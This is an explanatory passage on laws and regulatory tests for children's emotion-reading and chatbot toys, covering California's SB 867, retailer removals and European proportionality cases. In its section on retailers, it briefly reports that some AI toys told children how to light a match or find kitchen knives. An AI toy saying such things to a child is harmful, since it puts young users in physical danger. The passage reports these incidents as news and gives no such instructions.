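California's Senate Bill 867, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, bans a type of product rather than a use. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) forbids making, selling or stocking for sale any toy that includes a companion chatbot. It defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or made for play by children under 16, and a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The ban begins on 1 January 2027 and expires on 1 January 2031.

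The law does not mention cameras, biometric data or emotions, so whether it covers an emotion-reading product depends on whether the product also chats.

| Product | Does SB 867 ban its sale? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that holds open-ended conversations and reads the child's face | Yes | It includes a companion chatbot |
| A teddy bear that detects a sad voice and plays a lullaby | No | It reads emotions but does not converse |
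| A console dancing game that reads the player's face | No | It has no chatbot |
| A video-game dragon that can talk only about the game | No | The law excludes such characters |
| A dragon in a downloaded game that also chats about the child's day | Probably not | It may be a companion chatbot, but a download is not a physical product |

The exclusion for video-game characters applies only if the character cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, and cannot keep up a conversation about anything unrelated to the game. The law also excludes a stand-alone smart speaker that neither sustains a relationship nor produces replies likely to provoke an emotional response.

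A maker could therefore comply by removing the chatbot and keeping the camera and the emotion software. Letting parents switch off the chatbot, as Giella reports they can with the Miko 3, may not be enough, because the law bans any toy that "includes" one. Families may keep the robots they already own, which may continue to read faces.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's similar law on 24 November. Neither state has copied the EU's approach of restricting emotion reading directly.

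### What retailers have done

Retailers acted before either state's ban began. On 23 November 2026, Fairplay and more than 150 other organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling children's chatbot toys. By early December, Amazon had removed many of them. It told the U.S. PIRG Education Fund that brands selling AI-enabled toys "must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements", Giella reports.

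Amazon removed the toys after findings about what they said in conversation, not about emotion reading. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) describes toys that explained how to light a match or find kitchen knives. It is unclear whether Amazon's privacy requirements cover software that infers a child's mood. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Giella that a few toys had slipped through and called on Amazon to make its approval process transparent.

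*Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (Wingfield, 2026) reports that Walmart and Macy's have also stopped selling new AI toys. Walmart described a narrower policy to Giella, saying it blocks AI-powered or internet-connected children's toys that do not meet its certification requirements. That policy could cover an emotion-reading toy without a chatbot if the toy connects to the internet. According to Fairplay, eBay had not followed Amazon.

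A retailer can act within days, while a law may take months to pass and take effect. But a retailer can reverse its decision quietly, and its rules cover only its own shop, so Amazon's restrictions do not affect a game that a child downloads from a console's store.

### Whether bans are the right response

Supporters of the toy bans argue that companies are selling these products before anyone knows how to make them safe. Steve Padilla, the state senator who introduced California's bill, said that parents rely on safety laws for other toys, and that a pause gives the state time to develop protections. In a statement Tangermann quotes, R.J. Cross of the U.S. PIRG Education Fund said there is no consensus yet on how, or whether, AI should be part of children's lives.

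A ban also protects children without relying on their parents, including a child whose parent is too tired to read a privacy policy and a friend whose parents were never asked. This argument is at least as strong for emotion reading as for chatbots, because a parent who talks to a toy for an hour can hear it say something alarming but cannot see a wrong emotion label that the toy never shows.

The Reason Foundation, a US think tank that favours free markets, opposed the bill in March 2026. In testimony published as *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), it argued that the bill treated a toy with content filters and parental controls the same as one with no safeguards, which would leave makers no reason to compete on safety. The foundation wanted California to regulate AI in toys as it normally regulates toys, by identifying a hazard, setting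 a standard and holding makers to it.

Amazon's removals give this objection some support. Fairplay counts Miko among the removed brands, although PIRG's testers had noted improvements in the Miko 3. Miko says PIRG also found its safety guardrails to be the most consistent. If a maker loses its listing whether or not it improves, it has less reason to improve. Pre-approval could restore the incentive, but only if makers know what they must do to pass.

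Some of the foundation's other objections apply less to the final law. It feared that a draft covering products for anyone under 18 would include tutoring tools, but legislators later lowered the age to 16. It also warned that foreign companies would go on making chatbot toys while Californian ones could not. The law also bans the sale of imported chatbot toys in California, though the state may find it hard to police sellers abroad. The warning is stronger for exports, because Californian companies cannot legally make such toys even for children elsewhere.

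The foundation's best argument is that the ban postpones the problem. When it expires in 2031, legislators will still have to decide what a safe toy is, and manufacturers may have learned little in the meantime. Padilla answers that the state will use the time to write protections, but SB 867 does not require any agency to write standards, fund research or report back. Unless another law does, California could face the same questions in 2031.

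The EU's school ban could also block tools that help pupils, such as a school version of the emotion-sensitive tutor that D'Mello and colleagues tested. Schools could still use a tutor that infers confusion from typed answers, so pupils would lose only what the camera adds. That loss looks small for now, since nobody has shown that a camera adds much for young children.

The EU ban also avoids the foundation's main objection, because companies can still develop and sell emotion recognition outside schools and workplaces, where better evidence could emerge. The ban protects children at school, where they can't easily refuse, but children at home may be just as unable to refuse. At home, the Act relies on a notice now and on its duties for high-risk systems from December 2027.

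## How to judge whether the monitoring is proportionate

European law neither bans most emotion reading at home nor clearly allows it, so whether a particular game may do it depends largely on proportionality, a test of four questions. Does the monitoring have a legitimate aim? Does it achieve that aim? Could something less intrusive achieve it equally well? If not, does the benefit outweigh the harm to the child?

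The order of the questions matters because a company that fails one does not move on to the next. For example, a studio cannot justify the intrusion of a camera if counting failed jumps would help the child just as much.

### From police powers to game studios

Prussian courts developed proportionality in the nineteenth century to restrain the police, and European courts now apply it to public authorities generally. In 1990 the Court of Justice set out the full test in a case about an EU ban on giving hormones to livestock. It held that a ban must be suitable and necessary for a legitimate objective, lawmakers must choose the least burdensome of the suitable options, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aims.

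The European Court of Human Rights uses similar reasoning when a government interferes with privacy. British police arrested a boy of 11 for attempted robbery and kept his fingerprints and DNA indefinitely, even after he was acquitted. In 2008 the court held that keeping such data on everyone the police had suspected but never convicted was disproportionate, and that it could be especially harmful to children.

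The GDPR sets similar tests for companies. They need a specified and legitimate purpose, must minimise the data they use, and should not use personal data at all if they could reasonably achieve that purpose another way. These rules apply even when a parent has consented, so a studio must still show that it needs the camera.

### Impact assessments and the child's best interests

Companies answer most of these questions in a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In it, the company must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out measures to reduce them. If a high risk would remain, the company must consult the regulator before starting the processing.

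The ICO's *Using your assessment for your DPIA* says that in the UK, every service the Children's Code covers must do a data protection impact assessment. The ICO also offers sample assessments for a fictional game and a fictional connected toy. Its *Data protection impact assessments* advises companies to start early in the design and to consider consulting people before judging necessity and proportionality. A studio that wanted to read children's emotions to ease their frustration would have to write down why counting failed attempts or asking the child would not be enough. It should also record how often its software mislabels children's emotions.

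The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in decisions about children, and the ICO puts them first among the code's 15 standards. The law firm Fieldfisher quotes a passage of the code under which a company's commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy, but adds that the code does not stop companies from pursuing those interests. The benefits that can justify monitoring are therefore mainly the child's, and a studio's profit counts for little. Monitoring can also be in a child's best interests, for instance as part of a treatment that works.

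Since 5 February 2026, the date given in CMS's *UK data protection*, UK law has explicitly required online services that children are likely to use to consider how best to protect and support them. These services must take into account that children may be less aware of the risks and have different needs at different ages. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the ICO updated its guidance on children's data in May 2026 and told organisations to avoid profiling children "wherever possible".

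### What US law has instead

The United States has no general law that requires companies to show that their use of personal data is proportionate. COPPA partly addresses this by barring companies from making play depend on unnecessary disclosure or keeping data longer than they reasonably need. But once a parent has agreed to a properly disclosed purpose, the company does not have to prove that a camera works better than counting failed attempts.

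The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which are those likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Like a proportionality test, this weighs benefit against harm, but the FTC must prove the harm, whereas under the GDPR the company must be able to show that it complies. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so a child's discomfort at being watched would be a weak basis for a case.

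Research rules come closer to the European test. Federal regulations require ethics boards to check that researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. If a study exposes children to more than minimal risk, it must usually offer them a prospect of direct benefit. A studio's privately funded playtest normally falls outside these regulations.

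California's rules have moved furthest towards Europe's. The state's privacy law requires larger businesses to collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to their purposes. Since January 2026, its regulations have also required risk assessments from businesses that use personal information to train emotion recognition. Another Californian law, modelled on the UK Children's Code, would have made companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. In 2024 a federal appeals court kept that requirement on hold because it probably violated the companies' freedom of speech.

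### Angry callers in Hungary

The closest precedent on emotion recognition involved adults. Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls. Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and guessed how each caller had felt. It ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and staff then chose whom to call back. The bank stored the results with the recordings for 45 days, according to the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

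Budapest Bank did not tell customers it was analysing their emotions or let them object. Its own impact assessment found a high risk but offered no real measure to reduce it. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) notes that the bank also failed to properly weigh its interests against its customers' rights. In February 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions unless it could comply with the GDPR, and fined it 250 million forints (about €650,000). The law firm CMS still listed this as Hungary's highest GDPR fine in 2025.

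Much of the decision carries over to games at home. The bank wanted to keep its customers contented, as a studio does its players, and the authority did not accept that aim as enough. None of the breaches it found was of the GDPR's rule on special-category data, so a studio could still break the rules even if its emotion labels are ordinary personal data. A game that tells the family about the emotion reading and lets them turn it off would avoid the bank's most obvious failures, but the studio would still need safeguards that work in practice for children.

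### Pupils' faces in Sweden and France

In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority (IMY) fined the school board of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) for testing facial recognition on 22 upper-secondary pupils. It was the country's first GDPR fine (IMY, *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine*, 2019). For three weeks a camera filmed the pupils as they entered a classroom, and software matched their faces to stored pictures to record attendance. The board estimated that recording attendance by hand took ten minutes of every lesson and that the system would save the school 17,280 hours a year.

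The board had taken precautions that a toy maker might cite in its defence: the pupils' guardians had explicitly agreed, any pupil could decline, and the data stayed on an offline computer in a locked cupboard. Datainspektionen nevertheless held the consent invalid in *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), because pupils depend on their school for grades and future opportunities. It contrasted attendance monitoring with school photographs, for which a government inquiry had thought consent could be suitable.

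The authority also found the trial disproportionate, since a school can check attendance in ways that intrude less. The board argued that manual registers contained errors, but this did not persuade the authority. The test's small size and short length did not excuse it, because the GDPR has no exception for pilot projects. The board's risk assessment had concluded that the sensitive data needed no special risk assessment, and it never dealt with proportionality. MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021) reports that a Swedish court upheld the fine.

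France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, objected to a similar plan before it began. The region of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur wanted facial recognition gates at two high schools in Nice and Marseille. AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée des lycées* (2019) quotes the regulator's view that the system appeared neither necessary nor proportionate for making entry smoother and safer. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the CNIL had received an impact assessment, so completing one was not enough to satisfy the regulator.

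On 27 February 2020, the Marseille administrative court annulled the region's decision to launch the trial. In *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2020), the court found that a signed form did not adequately guarantee free and informed consent from pupils under the school's authority. It also found that the region had not shown that badges, with video surveillance if necessary, would be inadequate. The court imposed no fine but ordered the region to pay €1,000 towards the claimants' costs.

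These school cases apply only partly to play at home. They concerned recognising faces, which brings stricter rules than guessing a mood without identifying anyone. Consent failed because schools have power over their pupils, whereas a family shopping for a game is freer to refuse, although the child may not be. The reasoning about alternatives applies best, since a count of failed attempts may replace the camera in a game, as a register or a badge could at school. The Swedish case also weakens the argument that on-device processing is enough to make monitoring proportionate, because the school board lost even though it kept the data offline.

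### The UK regulator's doubts about emotion analysis

In the ICO's *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people* (2022), deputy commissioner Stephen Bonner said of biometric and emotion technologies, "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." The regulator had not yet seen any emotion AI that satisfied data protection requirements, and it had wider doubts about proportionality. However, Biometric Update's *UK regulator warns firms off AI emotional analysis* reports that the deputy commissioner saw little harm in entertainment uses as long as nobody used the results for important decisions. That view would cover a game that makes a cartoon frog copy the player's grin, but not a log of a child's moods that a parent or clinician acts on.

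In June 2025 the regulator, the ICO, called the science behind software that infers emotions "highly contested" in *Where we will focus*. In *Our plan of action*, it promised to "set a high bar" for the lawful use of such software and to act where it causes harm. *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026), the ICO's progress report nine months later, does not mention emotion inference. The ICO does not appear to have penalised anyone for reading children's emotions.

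The ICO has acted over missing impact assessments. In 2024 it reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex for introducing facial recognition for canteen payments without first assessing the risks to pupils. The ICO's *Reddit, Inc* (2026) announces a fine of £14,472,500 against the discussion site for lacking robust age checks and for not assessing the risks to children before January 2025. Reddit said it would appeal, according to Lexology's *ICO fines Reddit £14.5 million for children's privacy failures* (2026). Neither case involved emotions, but a studio that skipped its assessment would be making the same mistake with arguably more intimate data.

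### What a watched child may lose

Monitoring may harm a child even if the company encrypts every emotion label and deletes it on time. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to play, and the committee that monitors the Convention described play in 2013 as activity that children themselves initiate, control and structure. A game that uses a child's facial expressions to steer her takes away some of that control. This argument rests on a definition of play, not on a measured effect, and designers can reply that every video game already has rules and levels that the child did not choose. That reply is stronger when the child can see the difficulty setting than when she does not know about it.

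The committee's general comment on digital technology also says that surveillance of children should not be routine, indiscriminate or without the child's knowledge. Children should be able to object to surveillance by companies, schools or carers, who should always consider the least intrusive means.

There is some evidence that watching children changes how they feel about an activity. For *Turning Play into Work* (1975), Mark Lepper and David Greene gave 80 preschool children a new activity and told some of them that a television camera would monitor how well they did. When the researchers quietly observed the children in their classrooms two weeks later, those who had expected the camera showed less interest in the activity than the others. The camera in that experiment came with an adult's judgment of the child's performance, which may not be true of a game's camera. It is unclear whether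 months of emotion reading would have the same effect or children would stop noticing it.

Children also change their expressions when someone is watching. In a 1986 study, Pamela Cole gave preschool girls a disappointing prize and found that they smiled more when the researcher was in the room than when they were alone. A child whose mother reads the mood report has a similar reason to smile. If she does, the report would be less accurate and she would lose the chance to sulk in peace. Hiding the camera would solve the accuracy problem, but it would deceive the child.

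A machine's assessment of people's emotions may also affect what they believe they feel. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), by Victoria Hollis and colleagues, describes an experiment in which adults saw readings from a sensor on their skin. The researchers told some participants that the readings showed stress and others that they showed alertness. The groups' readings did not differ, but participants' ratings of their own emotions shifted towards the description they were given.

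Young children might be more suggestible because they are still learning the words for feelings, but this is untested. Jag Minhas, an emotion AI executive interviewed by McStay and Rosner, feared "a generation of people who have a very confined set of personalities" under the influence of algorithms. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician, thought that long-lived emotion records could harm a child's growth and self-definition. Parents and teachers also label children's feelings, sometimes wrongly, and this is part of how children learn to name emotions. But a child can tell a parent "I'm not angry, I'm thinking" and change the parent's mind, which few toys allow.

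### The best case for monitoring

Sonia Livingstone told McStay and Rosner that she partly agreed with the many people who just want to say "Stop!" to these products. She thought the health sector had the best case for them.

The strongest trial evidence comes from autism therapy. In 2019 Catalin Voss and colleagues at Stanford published a randomised trial of 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12. Some wore smart glasses at home that recognised facial expressions and told the child which emotion they showed, while the rest had only their usual treatment. After six weeks, the children with glasses gained about 4.6 points more on a standard social skills scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Three other main measures also favoured the glasses, but those differences could have been due to chance.

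The camera on the glasses pointed outwards, so the software read the faces of the child's family. The trial is therefore good evidence that emotion recognition can help a child, but not that reading the child's own face helps.

GuessWhat, the phone game that Washington used to collect images of children's faces, films the child in 90-second sessions. Afterwards the parent can delete the video, share it with the researchers or make it public, and families could take part without sharing any. The therapy is a game of charades between parent and child, which needs no emotion software. The videos serve mainly to train a classifier that might later help other children. That may be a good reason to collect them, but parents should know that it is separate from their own child's therapy.

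The next best argument for monitoring is that it could detect distress. A child who is being bullied may tell nobody, and a child who cannot speak may have no way to. Defenders can argue that missing such a child is far worse than a false alarm, so even a poor detector is worth having, like a smoke alarm that sometimes goes off when nothing is burning. But a family can check for a fire in seconds, whereas checking for hidden distress means questioning a child who may be happy, and after enough false alarms the parents may stop checking. No trial appears to have shown that an emotion-reading toy or game finds distressed children whom adults had missed. A toy that offers to fetch an adult when a child asks for help would miss children who don't ask, but it would seldom raise a false alarm.

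Monitoring could also improve games for children who cannot answer questionnaires. Rating scales work poorly with young children, and children who do not speak are often left out of testing. If designers could learn from their faces, these children would have some influence on products made for them. But the software performs worst on spontaneous expressions, and nobody has shown that it does better with these children. A person who knows the child would probably interpret the child's expressions better.

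### Four cases compared

The table applies the test to four uses of the same kind of software. No regulator appears to have ruled on any of these cases, so the outcomes are judgments based on current evidence.

| Case | Legitimate aim? | Does it work? | Is there a less intrusive way? | Is the gain worth the cost? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial game adjusts its difficulty live at home | Yes, if the aim is to help the child, not to prolong play | Unproven for young children | Yes: count failed attempts or ask | Not reached | The less intrusive way; the game fails |
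| A two-hour playtest with the child's assent | Yes: a better game | Partly, and the researchers can check | Not for every moment of play | Yes, if the child can stop and the studio deletes the video | The low cost; the playtest passes |
| A standing emotion report to parents | Yes: understanding the child | Unproven, and often wrong | Usually: talk to the child | No, even if the report were accurate | The high cost; the report fails |
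| A therapy game under clinical supervision | Yes: treatment | Only a trial can show | Only if the game works as well without the readings | Yes, if the benefit is real | Proof that it works; the game passes only with a trial |

The aim decides none of the four cases, but it would decide a fifth, in which a game reads boredom to sell a jetpack. If selling to children through their moods is not a legitimate aim, as the UN committee holds, that game fails on its aim alone.

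The studio with the live game has one good reply, which is that counting failed attempts does not distinguish a miserable child from one who laughs at each fall, and a camera might. To rely on this argument, the studio would need to compare a version of the game that uses the camera with one that counts failures and offers help. If the camera version made play better for the children, counting failures would no longer be an equally good and less intrusive alternative. Analysing the images on the device and keeping nothing could then make the remaining loss of privacy small enough to accept.

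In the playtest, the designers would watch a video of the session anyway, so letting software label it adds little intrusion. Questionnaires cannot capture each moment, and a person in the room would watch the child as much as a camera does. The main reason the monitoring is proportionate is that its time is limited. A game played for an hour a day would observe a child for 365 hours in a year, more than 180 times as long as the playtest. The child also knows that this is a test, has agreed to it and goes home afterwards. The family should receive its payment even if the child stops early, because otherwise the parent has a reason to talk the child out of stopping. The designers should ask the children about the moments the software picked out, which most home products cannot do.

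A regulator could reject the parents' report today for lack of evidence that it works. Better software might remove that objection, but it would make the intrusion worse, because a parent reading an accurate report would learn every day about a crush, a grudge or a fear that the child had decided to keep to herself. Some parents would use that knowledge kindly, and a short period of monitoring might be justified for a child whom a clinician already believes to be in danger. But a standing report for every family takes away children's choice of what to tell their parents.

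For the therapy game, clinical supervision reduces the potential harm, because a trained person can overrule a wrong label and stop the recording when it no longer helps. But supervision is not evidence that the emotion readings contribute to the treatment. A trial could test this by giving some children the full game and others the same game with the readings switched off. If both groups improved equally, the clinic should use the version without the camera. The GDPR makes no exception for pilots, so the trial must also be proportionate. It can meet that standard with few children, a fixed end date and an ethics board that can halt it.
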